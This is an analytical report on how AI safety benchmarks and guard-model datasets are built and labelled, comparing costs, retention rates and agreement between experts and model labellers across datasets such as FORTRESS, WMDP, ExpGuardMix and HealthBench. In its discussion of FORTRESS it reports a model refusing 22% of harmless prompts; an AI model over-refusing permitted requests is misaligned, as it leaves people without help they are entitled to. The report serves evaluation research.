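One undergraduate in communication studies, a native Mandarin speaker familiar with Chinese social media, wrote all the prompts and assigned the first labels. A lead annotator with experience in language data then checked every decision. Zaghouani and colleagues argue that knowing how people write online matters more here than formal training, which is plausible for coded or indirect language. But one person's vocabulary reflects one age group and a few websites. The lead annotator also saw the student's labels before making a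 judgment, so the project could not measure how often two people would agree independently. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Many of the labels also add no information beyond the prompt's topic. Every prompt about illegal trade has the label "refuse" and every satirical prompt "redirect", so recognising the topic is enough to get the right label for 898 of the 1,544 prompts (58%).

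The following table sets these records beside Trident-Bench. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Benchmark | Who checked the items | Final size | Known losses | Published pay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident-Bench | Graduates with relevant coursework, six votes per pair | 2,635 pairs | 365 of 3,000 candidates | Over $18,000 in total |
| FORTRESS | One independent expert per harmful prompt | 1,010 harmful prompts, 500 of them public | 60 marking schemes, from a pool of unknown size | $28–31 an hour |
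| LabSafety Bench | PhD students and postdocs, at least two per question | 765 multiple-choice and 3,128 open-ended questions | No count of discarded drafts | – |
| MedSafetyBench | The research team, plus 25 doctors for a sample | 1,800 requests | The team edited inadequate requests | $5 per doctor |
| WMDP | At least two experts from different organisations | 3,668 questions | An earlier count was 489 higher | Over $200,000 in total |
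| ChiSafe-PAS | One lead annotator | 1,897 prompts, 1,544 of them labelled | 353 prompts await labels | – |

### What the published prices cover

WMDP cost about 55 dollars per question, nearly eight times as much as a finished pair in Trident-Bench, but the two figures cover different work. For Trident-Bench, Hui and colleagues paid people to check model-written text, whereas the WMDP total covers developing the whole benchmark, including questions that experts wrote.

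At the other extreme, Han and colleagues paid 25 doctors five dollars each, or 125 dollars for 625 judgements. That is 20 cents per judgement, a fifth of what a vote cost in Trident-Bench, even though the doctors had much more training. The pay worked out to at least 20 dollars an hour, far below what doctors usually earn, so the survey must have depended partly on goodwill. That is hard to scale up, since collecting 18,000 votes in the same way would take 720 doctors.

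The red teamers who wrote FORTRESS earned between 28 and 31 dollars an hour. There is little reliable public information about what doctors, lawyers or financial professionals earn for labelling AI data, so any cost estimate for their work has to use an assumed rate.

### A simple cost model

The cost of checking is the number of items, times the votes per item, times the minutes per vote, times the hourly rate:

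$$C = N \times v \times \frac{m}{60} \times w$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $v$ the votes on each, $m$ the minutes per vote and $w$ the hourly pay in dollars. For example, Trident-Bench had 3,000 candidates with six votes on each, or 18,000 votes. If each vote took two minutes, the work would take 600 hours. At an assumed specialist rate of 150 dollars an hour, it would cost 90,000 dollars, five times what Hui and colleagues reported spending.

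The next table varies the two uncertain quantities for the same 18,000 votes. The first row uses the 36 seconds per request that the doctors had in MedSafetyBench.

| Time per vote | Total hours | At $20 an hour | At $30 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 180 | $3,600 | $5,400 | $27,000 |
| 2 minutes | 600 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $225,000 |

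Specialists who spend 36 seconds per check cost 27,000 dollars at the specialist rate, while graduates who spend five minutes per check at 30 dollars an hour cost 45,000 dollars. A builder who reports only the reviewers' credentials therefore leaves out the time they spent, which is half of what determines the price and probably affects quality a good deal.

The formula covers only the checking. If $g$ is the cost of producing one draft and $r$ is the retention rate, the cost of each item in the finished benchmark is

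$$c = \frac{g + v \times m \times w / 60}{r}$$

For Trident-Bench, $g$ was close to zero because models wrote the drafts. At two minutes per check and 150 dollars an hour, each finished pair would cost about 34 dollars. For WMDP, two checks at the same speed and rate would cost 10 dollars per question, leaving about 45 of the 55 dollars for writing, planning and removing sensitive material. On these assumptions, writing the questions cost much more than checking them.

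The cost of writing a draft helps to explain why some teams repair faulty items and others discard them. Suppose that repairing an item takes ten minutes of editing and two new checks, which costs 35 dollars at the specialist rate. If a draft costs 45 dollars to write and 10 dollars to check, and 88% of drafts pass, a replacement costs about 63 dollars, so repair is cheaper. If a model writes the draft for almost nothing, a replacement costs about 11 dollars, so discarding the faulty item is cheaper. A low retention rate can therefore reflect cheap drafts as much as strict reviewers.

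Both formulas leave out recruitment, training, software and the time researchers spend on guidelines and disputes. These costs don't grow much with the number of items, so they add the most per item in small benchmarks.

### Spending the budget on fewer items

SimpleSafetyTests (2023) has 100 harmful prompts across five areas of harm. One unsafe reply changes a model's score by a percentage point, and an average of 20 prompts per area is too few to compare similar models. The set can reveal a serious weakness, but it is poor evidence that a model has none. Its small size does make human review practical. At two minutes per reply, a person can read all of a model's replies in under three and a half hours, so no LLM judge is needed, which removes one source of error.

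With larger budgets, builders can add more information to each item, such as a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt, which helps show whether a model with a low risk score also refuses safe requests. In FORTRESS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested, at 14 out of 100, but it also refused 22% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model.

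Under the cost model, three votes on each harmless counterpart, at two minutes per vote and 150 dollars an hour, add 15 dollars to an item. A budget of 90,000 dollars would then pay for 2,000 candidates with nine votes each instead of 3,000 with six. Hui and colleagues could have avoided this drop in candidates by collecting votes on harmless counterparts instead of on safe responses, which their scoring doesn't use.

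Builders can also write a separate marking scheme for every item. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, takes this approach furthest. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the tested model must write the next reply in each. HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, reports that the 262 physicians who helped develop it came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. They wrote 48,562 different grading criteria, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). That averages almost ten per conversation and about 185 per physician.

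These criteria let a grader credit one part of an answer, such as recommending urgent care, and withhold credit for another, such as failing to ask about other medicines. They would also be expensive to produce at market rates. At two minutes per criterion and $150 an hour, writing the full set would cost about $243,000, or $49 per conversation. This estimate is illustrative and doesn't describe what OpenAI paid.

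HealthBench took a great deal of physicians' time to build, but it covers more than safety, so researchers still need a small dataset aimed directly at safety. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* uses HealthBench to measure medical capability and PatientSafetyBench to measure safety. PatientSafetyBench has 466 short patient queries in five risk categories, including dangerous advice and overconfident diagnosis.

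The HealthBench criteria that several physicians validated separate OpenAI's models less than the full benchmark does. OpenAI reports scores for seven of its models on the full benchmark and on HealthBench Consensus, a version it describes as "validated by 2+ physicians". Scores range from 32% to 60% on the full benchmark and from 83% to 93% on the Consensus version. The Consensus criteria may be more trustworthy, but most of these models already seem to meet them. A different selection, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 examples and, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), is better at exposing models' limitations. OpenAI's scores on it range from 0% to 32%.

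Some medical researchers have had experts review each case in even more detail. A study of AI advice to doctors, described in ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*, used only 100 consultations from Stanford Health Care. Its 29 board-certified physicians produced more than 12,000 evaluations of clinical decisions, or over 120 for each consultation. This detail helps to explain where an answer goes wrong, but the results still depend on 100 cases from one health system.

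FORTRESS has a similar problem in its smaller categories. Only nine of its 500 public prompts concern illegal weapons, so each one accounts for 11% of a model's score in that category. Using several questions to grade each response makes its score more precise, but doesn't show how the model would respond to other requests about illegal weapons.

Part of a budget may also pay for unpublished prompts. Knight and colleagues kept about half of their prompts private so that developers could not train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model that does much better on the public half than on the private half may have trained on the public prompts. But outside researchers can't check the labels of the private half, so they have to trust the builder's review. Keeping half the prompts private also roughly doubles the cost of a public benchmark of a given size.

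### Keeping a hand-checked benchmark current

A benchmark can also lose items after publication. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157 questions, but the later paper has 3,668, which is 489 (12%) fewer. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge written by specialists, also shrank. Li, the first author of the WMDP paper, lists it at 3,000 questions on a personal page, while the later version has 2,500. Builders may remove questions because they are wrong, sensitive or easy to find online, so these reductions are not error rates. They do suggest that expert-written tests are often revised after they are first published.

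How quickly a benchmark becomes outdated depends on its subject. The American Medical Association last revised its nine principles in 2001, so a request that breached them when Han and colleagues published MedSafetyBench probably still does. Online slang changes much faster. Zaghouani and colleagues want ChiSafe-PAS to be a maintained resource with documented versions, because people find new wordings for their requests as detection systems catch up with the old ones. FORTRESS could become outdated for a different reason, because its prompts target weaknesses that red teamers found in models available in spring 2025. Developers may have fixed those weaknesses without making their models safer in general.

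There seems to be no published figure for the cost of maintaining any of these benchmarks, but the cost model gives a rough estimate. Suppose a benchmark like Trident-Bench replaces a fifth of its pairs each year, using the same six votes, and has one specialist reread each of the remaining prompts. At two minutes per vote and 150 dollars an hour, the replacements cost 18,000 dollars and the rereading about 10,500 dollars. The total is just under a third of the 90,000 dollars that the original review would have cost at those rates.

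The estimate is sensitive to how the prompts are made. Replacing prompts like those in FORTRESS means searching for new weaknesses by hand, which takes much longer than reading a draft. If writing one prompt, its harmless counterpart and its marking scheme took two hours at 30 dollars an hour, replacing a fifth of the 1,010 prompts each year would cost about 12,000 dollars, excluding review. The real figure could be higher, since Knight and colleagues note that finding a single weakness can take hours.

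Each replacement also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, since scores may rise only because the new prompts are easier. The builders can keep some old prompts in every version for comparison, but developers have had the longest time to train on those. The builders can instead run earlier models on the new version, if those models are still available. This requires little expert time if a machine grades the replies, but much more if people do.

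## How large safety datasets get their labels from models

If a specialist charges $150 an hour, a two-minute check costs $5. Three checks on each of 25,000 prompts would cost $375,000, so builders of datasets that size usually have models assign the labels. ExpGuardMix, which Choi and colleagues released in March 2026, is a useful example because they published the number of prompts left after each stage.

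The dataset has 58,928 items. About 62% (36,746) are general prompts from older safety datasets and real chatbot conversations. The other 22,182 are prompts about finance, healthcare and law that a model wrote for the project.

### From Wikipedia terms to labelled prompts

Choi and colleagues wanted requests whose harm depends on technical vocabulary, so they started from terms instead of professional rules. A program collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories, then used Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, to remove the titles of pages about people, organisations and places. GPT-4o picked out terms that could appear in a harmful request, and three annotators voted on its list. This left 2,646 terms: 989 for finance, 1,012 for healthcare and 645 for law.

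GPT-4o then wrote 26,460 prompts, exactly ten per term, using the summary of each term's Wikipedia article as background. Some are harmful requests and others are harmless questions about the same subjects. It is unclear how the harmless prompts fit into this total, because the instructions called for ten harmful prompts per term, which would already account for all of it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max each labelled every prompt. Each model had to write out its reasoning before choosing one of 13 harm categories, such as fraud or privacy violation, or "unharmful". A prompt stayed in the dataset if at least two models chose the same category. Finally, a program removed prompts nearly identical to others.

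| Domain | Generated | All three models agreed | Two agreed | Left after voting | Left after removing duplicates | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 9,890 | 7,476 (76%) | 2,219 (22%) | 9,695 | 9,068 | 92% |
| Healthcare | 10,120 | 5,110 (50%) | 4,171 (41%) | 9,281 | 7,712 | 76% |
| Law | 6,450 | 4,432 (69%) | 1,785 (28%) | 6,217 | 5,402 | 84% |
| All | 26,460 | 17,018 (64%) | 8,175 (31%) | 25,193 | 22,182 | 84% |

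ExpGuardMix's overall retention rate is close to Trident-Bench's 88%, but the losses have different causes. Trident-Bench discarded only pairs that a reviewer had objected to. In ExpGuardMix, the vote removed 1,267 prompts and later filtering removed 3,011, so the dataset probably lost more prompts to repetition than to doubtful labels. Both projects lost the largest share in medicine and the smallest in finance. Medical requests may be harder to classify under either method.

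Choi and colleagues also removed any item whose final label contradicted the instruction used to generate it, such as a prompt that GPT-4o was told to make harmful but the labelling models classified as harmless. They don't report how many items this removed. The 25,193 prompts left after voting are exactly those with a majority, so any items removed by this check must be among the 3,011 or outside these totals.

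### What the same-category rule catches

If three models can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", at least two of them will always agree, so a simple majority vote would never discard anything. With 14 options they can all differ. Three models choosing at random would produce a matching pair only about 20% of the time:

$$1 - \frac{13}{14} \times \frac{12}{14} \approx 0.20$$

All 1,267 rejections therefore came from asking the models for a category. The rule is stricter about the type of harm than about whether there is any harm. If the three models label a request as violence, harassment and hate speech, the rule discards it, even though all three labels are harmful categories. If two label it as fraud and the third as "unharmful", the rule keeps it. Differing labels for the type of harm may partly explain the losses in healthcare. A question about misusing a prescription drug could count as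 self-harm, controlled substances or unqualified professional advice, so each model could give it a different harmful label.

Voting also does little to correct mistakes that the models share. Suppose each of three models mislabels 10% of prompts as safe or unsafe. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of prompts. But if all three make the same mistake on 5% of prompts, and each independently mislabels 5% of the rest, the majority will be wrong on about 5.7%. Choi and colleagues sensibly used models from different developers to reduce this risk, but those developers train their models on much of the same public text, so some shared mistakes are likely.

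The same-category rule is better at catching false alarms than missed harms, because models that wrongly see harm in a prompt may choose different categories, while models that miss the harm all choose "unharmful". If all three models took "haircut" literally, the check against the original instruction would remove the prompt. This would prevent a wrong label but also lose the kind of request that Choi and colleagues wanted to collect.

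A wrong label is more likely to survive if GPT-4o and the labelling models all treat a prompt as harmful only because it sounds harmful. One published example is a question about how to do arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome with different bookmakers so that the odds guarantee a profit. Choi and colleagues present the request as harmful because many betting platforms forbid the practice, though they note that it isn't always illegal. The question looks harmless under the instructions given to the bank employees who checked the finance test items, which were to mark a prompt unsafe only if the user was clearly seeking illegal behaviour or a way around the law.

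These employees checked only finance, the domain where the models agreed most often. All three models chose the same category for 76% of finance prompts but only 50% of healthcare prompts. A good result in finance is therefore weak evidence that the healthcare labels are correct.

### Machine labels for training, human labels for testing

In WildGuardMix, models labelled most of the 86,759 training items and crowdworkers labelled the 1,725 test items. Choi and colleagues count 1,888 training items from real conversations and 9,491 that people wrote, so models presumably wrote the other 87% or so. The test set covers 13 risk categories and has roughly equal numbers of plain requests and requests designed to get past a model's safeguards.

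This division of labour makes sense because label errors matter less in training data than in test data. A guard model learns from thousands of examples, so one wrong label has little effect, and random errors partly cancel out. Each wrong label in the test set directly affects every system's score.

If the labelling model consistently mislabels a certain type of request, the guard model will learn the same error. A test set with human labels can expose this. In ExpGuardMix, however, the same three models labelled both the training data and the medical and legal test items, so a guard model trained on the dataset could be marked correct for repeating their mistakes.

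### Sending disagreements to people

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had people decide the label when models gave different ones. Their dataset, GuardZoo, was released in May 2026 and combines 32,460 items from nine older datasets, including 6,939 from WildGuardMix. The older datasets used different definitions of harm, so the team relabelled everything under 15 shared categories. Three models labelled each item as safe or unsafe and assigned categories to the unsafe ones. If all three gave exactly the same answer, the team accepted it.

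The models agreed on 20,133 items (62%), and the other 12,327 went to human annotators. In ExpGuardMix, all three models agreed on 64% of the prompts. Under the same rule, people would have had to read the other 9,442, including half of the healthcare prompts.

Mo and colleagues call the human stage "expert adjudication". The annotators were a core team of 20 to 30 people at a data services company, and over 80% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. They trained on the categories, completed trial work and passed an exam. Mo and colleagues also reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations themselves and arranged daily spot checks. These are good precautions, but the annotators' qualifications are general. The categories include cyberattacks and mental health crises, where someone trained in computer security or psychology could well choose a different label.

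The paper's abstract calls the whole benchmark human-annotated, but models alone assigned 62% of the final labels. Some of these model labels may have replaced human ones, since the nine sources include BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, which both contain hand-labelled material.

At two minutes per item and 30 dollars an hour, reading the disputed items once would cost about 12,300 dollars. Reading all 32,460 items would cost about 20,000 dollars more. Skipping the agreed items saves a fairly modest amount, but it means that nobody looks for errors that all three models share. A human check of even a few hundred of the agreed items would have given some idea of how common those errors are.

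### Automating the whole build

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) presented SafetyFlow as the first fully automated system for building safety benchmarks. It uses agents, which are language models that write and run code to complete a task, for nearly every step. Seven agents sort texts into categories, write new prompts for thinly covered categories, reword and translate prompts, remove duplicates and filter the results. The last agent adjusts the difficulty when the benchmark is run.

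The system started with about two million texts and produced a benchmark of 23,446 prompts. Of the raw texts, 48% came from existing datasets, 31% from language models and 22% from websites. The build took 93.95 hours on up to eight graphics processors. Writing new prompts took 33.6 hours and filtering took 24.6.

Zhu and colleagues report that the full process succeeded in 60% of trials. If every failed attempt ran to the end, a successful build would take an average of 157 hours, or about six and a half days. The real average is probably lower, because some failures would show up early.

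The filter removes prompts that seem harmless, as well as prompts that none of a random selection of models answered unsafely. Without it, the benchmark would have 69,436 prompts, and the gap between the safest and least safe models would be about 13 percentage points instead of 33. The wider gap makes models easier to rank, but readers can't treat the scores as failure rates on typical harmful requests, because the filter removes the requests that models handle well.

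Automated selection may also make some labelling errors more likely to stay in the dataset. If the system mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one, models will usually answer it, and the system may count the helpful answer as unsafe and keep the prompt as a good test. Nobody reads the prompts individually to catch these errors.

The "fully automated" process also depended on human decisions. Zhu and colleagues wrote the agents' tools. They chose the threshold for duplicates themselves because the agents' usual setting left too many similar prompts. They also had the system combine categories from three earlier benchmarks, after finding that models asked to invent categories gave unstable and incomplete lists. Most of the time saving comes from people making these decisions once instead of for every prompt.

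### Training a classifier on expert labels

Another way to reduce the expert time needed is to have professionals label a few thousand examples and then train a classifier to imitate them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, did this for its study *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers needed to stop participants from receiving harmful advice during live conversations with a chatbot, and no person could have checked every reply in time.

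A commercial partner recruited licensed professionals, including clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors. They wrote grading rules and rated about 6,700 examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Two people rated each example, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than one point.

Agreement was low, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the domain. The five-point scale may explain part of this, since the basic form of kappa treats a difference of one point as complete disagreement. The team excluded graders with a kappa below 0.21 from the final grades and removed examples whose ratings varied too much, which left 6,274.

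The classifier was 96% accurate at separating safe from harmful advice in examples it had not seen. GPT-4o reached 93% without special training, so the expert labels improved on a strong general model by only three percentage points, though they also made it possible to use a much smaller model. The test compared levels 0 and 1 with levels 3 and 4 and left out level 2, where the difficult cases are likely to be. A version that had to predict the exact level was right 70% of the time. Removing disputed examples probably made both tests easier.

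In the main study, the classifier checked every reply that GPT-4o gave to 2,302 people in 20-minute conversations. If it flagged a reply, the system generated another before the participant saw the flagged one. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

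Human review of the flags mattered because false alarms easily outnumber real cases when harm is rare. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier is 96% accurate on both safe and harmful replies, it will raise about 42 false alarms for every harmful reply it catches. But reviewers checked only flagged replies, so the 0.09% figure leaves out any harmful advice the classifier missed.

### Marking schemes written by a model

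Models can also write the criteria for grading replies. In October 2026, *Beyond Binary Labels* introduced DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English, each with its own marking scheme. FORTRESS has a similar design, but people wrote its schemes.

A model first combined 204 provisions from public safety guidelines into 84 types of risk, and members of a safety team revised the definitions. One model then wrote the prompts, and another, Hy3, wrote the marking schemes. A typical scheme is about 4,000 characters long and lists four or five ways a reply could be harmful, along with exceptions such as a general explanation of a concept. If a person took an hour to write each scheme at $30 an hour, the full set would cost about $105,000.

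Human reviewers accepted 324 of 336 sampled prompts and 251 of 252 sampled schemes, a respectable result for machine-written material. The 12 rejected prompts are 3.6% of the sample. At that rate, the whole benchmark would contain about 125 faulty prompts.

The next table gives each judge's agreement with human labels on 236 replies, first with general safety instructions and then with the marking schemes.

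| Judge | General instructions | Marking scheme for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 89.4% |

The schemes helped all three judges, so the improvement doesn't depend on having the same model write and apply them. But the headline figure of 95% comes from Hy3, which also wrote the schemes, so about 90% is a better guide to what other judges can achieve. The judges also agreed with one another more often when they used the schemes, which is expected because they were following the same detailed instructions. If a scheme omits a type of harm, all of them may miss it.

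### Coverage, cost and speed of renewal

Builders of these datasets argue that automation lets them cover more risks. SafetyFlow's benchmark has 265 subcategories with an average of 88 prompts each, and ExpGuardMix draws on 2,646 technical terms. Much of ExpGuardMix also seems to be new, since Choi and colleagues found close matches in WildGuardMix for only 5.1% of ExpGuardMix's items. However, their threshold would miss prompts that express the same idea in different words.

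A large dataset can still have important gaps. Of GuardZoo's 10,647 unsafe items with a single category, only 70 concern child abuse and 132 a mental health crisis. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may not reflect the variety of real requests, and ExpGuardMix is entirely in English. Automated labelling may also be least reliable where professional knowledge matters most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models do badly on socioeconomic questions because they struggle to judge the safety of requests for professional advice. If so, models will also struggle to label those requests.

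Machine labels are clearly cheaper for large training sets, although Choi and colleagues call their method much cheaper than hiring experts without giving a price. Their three models produced 79,380 labels for the generated prompts. At 5 dollars per specialist check, that many human labels would cost about 397,000 dollars. If a machine label cost two cents, the total would be about 1,600 dollars. SafetyFlow's build used roughly 720 processor-hours, which would cost about 1,440 dollars at an assumed 2 dollars an hour, or 6 cents per finished prompt. This estimate excludes fees for commercial models and the work of developing the system, but it is still far below the 7 dollars per pair that Hui and colleagues paid.

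The argument is weaker for test sets, which are much smaller. Choi and colleagues say limited resources kept them from having experts check the 1,311 medical and legal test items. Three specialist checks per item would cost about 20,000 dollars, close to what Hui and colleagues spent on Trident-Bench. The project may not have been able to afford that, but it is a small fraction of the cost of checking the training data.

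Automation also makes a benchmark quicker to update. SafetyFlow can produce 5,000 prompts in about a day, whereas the red teamers behind FORTRESS spent almost four weeks on 1,010. But a benchmark rebuilt from old texts won't necessarily cover new risks, and nearly half of SafetyFlow's raw material came from existing datasets. *Beyond Binary Labels* acknowledges a similar limitation in DiagSafe, whose model-written definitions may miss rare, emerging or local harms. If a rebuild also uses newer models to label and filter the prompts, new scores are even harder to compare with old ones.

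## Agreement experiments: experts against experts, and experts against models

Benchmark builders who use models to assign labels usually defend those labels by having people judge some of the same items and reporting how often the people and models agree. Choi and colleagues did this for the finance part of ExpGuardTest, the test set of ExpGuardMix. Three co-authors employed at a bank checked all 964 finance items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 between their final labels and the models' labels for prompts, and 0.98 for responses.

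If harmful and harmless prompts were equally common, a kappa of 0.89 would mean the reviewers overturned about 53 of the 964 prompt labels. That is a low error rate for machine labels, provided the check was a fair test.

### What the finance reviewers saw

Three reviewers saw each request with the label the models had already given it, and voted "safe" or "unsafe". In a second round, they looked at each other's votes. The label that at least two reviewers chose became final, even if the models had chosen the other one.

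Showing the models' label first may have biased the reviewers towards it, since accepting a label takes less thought than overturning it when someone is unsure about a request. Suppose the reviewers would have disagreed with the models on 15% of a balanced set if they had worked blind, which is a kappa of 0.70. If they went along with the displayed label in two-thirds of those cases, the disagreement would fall to 5% and kappa would rise to 0.90. Nobody knows whether this happened, but one person could have checked by reviewing 200 items with the labels hidden, which would take under seven hours at two minutes each.

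The reviewers also used a narrower definition of "unsafe" than the models did. They looked only for attempts to break or get around the law, whereas some of the models' harm categories, such as misinformation and unqualified professional advice, include many lawful requests. With such different definitions, a kappa of 0.89 is surprisingly high. Nearly all the harmful finance prompts may involve breaking the law, in which case the two definitions give the same answer, or the reviewers may have relied on the label they were shown. The published figures fit both explanations.

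The response labels were probably easier to check. Choi and colleagues used one model to write compliant answers and another to write refusals, so a reviewer could check many labels just by seeing whether the reply was a refusal.

The difference in definitions would matter more in medicine. One published example is a question about how to perform a standard wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three models labelled it as unqualified professional advice, so it was classed as harmful by majority vote. Under the finance reviewers' rule it would be safe, and most doctors would presumably agree, since the test is routine. No expert checked the 771 medical items or the 540 legal items, so mistakes like this could remain in the test set.

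### How often doctors agree with one another

Experts rarely agree with one another as closely as Choi and colleagues' reviewers agreed with the models. The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a model's reply met a given criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, 94% of which were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

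The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65%. The implied kappa is only about 0.37, a rough estimate from the published totals because Borgohain and Mariathas don't report a kappa for the physicians.

Differences in how strict physicians are account for little of the disagreement. Which physician gave the label explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty.

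This is encouraging for benchmark builders, because they can add a missing fact to a prompt but can't resolve an open medical question. Still, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from doctors who would have answered differently on another day.

Clinicians seem to agree about as often on mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about severe symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. OpenAI gives no figure corrected for chance agreement. Kappa, which makes that correction, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the replies were undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28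 if only a fifth were.

The same clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from a new model than from GPT-4o. Agreement of 71–77% is a weak basis for declaring any single reply safe, but it may be enough to detect a gap that large, because some disputed verdicts cancel out over hundreds of replies.

Two smaller medical studies found somewhat better agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians judged 911 items and agreed with a kappa of 0.51. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to 200 questions, and their average kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on the model. They judged whether answers were correct, which is probably easier to agree on than whether a reply is safe.

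### Two groups of mental health specialists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement. After a 90-minute training session, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common threshold of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. The licensed professionals who rated personal advice for the UK AI Security Institute, also on a five-point scale, agreed about as poorly.

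In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist rated 170 replies 4 out of 5 on this scale, and the first gave 163 of those replies a 2. More training might have narrowed the gap, but only by persuading one to adopt the other's standard.

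The low correlations exaggerate the disagreement on some of the other scales. One psychiatrist's average scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78, so nearly all of these ratings were at the top of the scale. When scores vary this little, the correlation will be low even if raters are close. Across all the scales, ratings were typically about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales inconsistently, once with 5 as the best score and once with 5 as the most harmful, so it is hard to tell which raters were strict.

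The experts disagreed more over replies about suicide and self-harm than over replies about attention disorders. The average deviation was 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for attention disorders. The gap is modest, but the greater disagreement was on the topic where a mistake could be fatal.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found far higher agreement. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each. They rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.77. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings, and pairs of clinicians agreed about 83% of the time on average.

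Agreement was much lower on an earlier version of the same test. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians matched one another on 48% of ratings of whether the chatbot detected risk and 36% of ratings of whether it responded appropriately. The developers then rewrote the scoring guide. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the improved agreement between clinicians and model judges partly to narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. These changes probably helped the clinicians agree with one another too.

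However, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that makes the test, and they trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The new scoring guide also settles the question that divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists by classifying a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. A clear rule like this makes a test more consistent, but the resulting agreement doesn't show that clinicians elsewhere would choose the same rule.

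The next table sets the results side by side. The statistics differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Three bank employees, compared with three models | 964 finance items, safe or unsafe | Kappa 0.89 for prompts, 0.98 for responses |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 29,511 cases, criterion met or not | 77.5% of cases, kappa roughly 0.37 |
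| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | More than 1,800 replies, desirable or not | 71–77% |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Two physicians | 911 items | Kappa 0.51 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Ten physicians | Five models' answers to 200 questions | Average kappa 0.56–0.66 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 replies on eight five-point scales | Intraclass correlation 0.09–0.30 |
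| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | 90 conversations, five ratings each | Alpha 0.77 |

In the comparisons between people and models, only Choi and colleagues showed people the models' answers first, and their figures are the highest in the table. Seeing those answers may have raised the agreement, but the task may have too, because spotting a prompt that a model wrote to be harmful is easier than grading replies, which most of the other experts did.

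### When a model agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another

OpenAI used the HealthBench judgements to test GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge. It scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing when a reply meets a criterion and when it doesn't. The physicians' scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) closely reproduced the model's score on 3,000 of the graded replies, getting 0.707.

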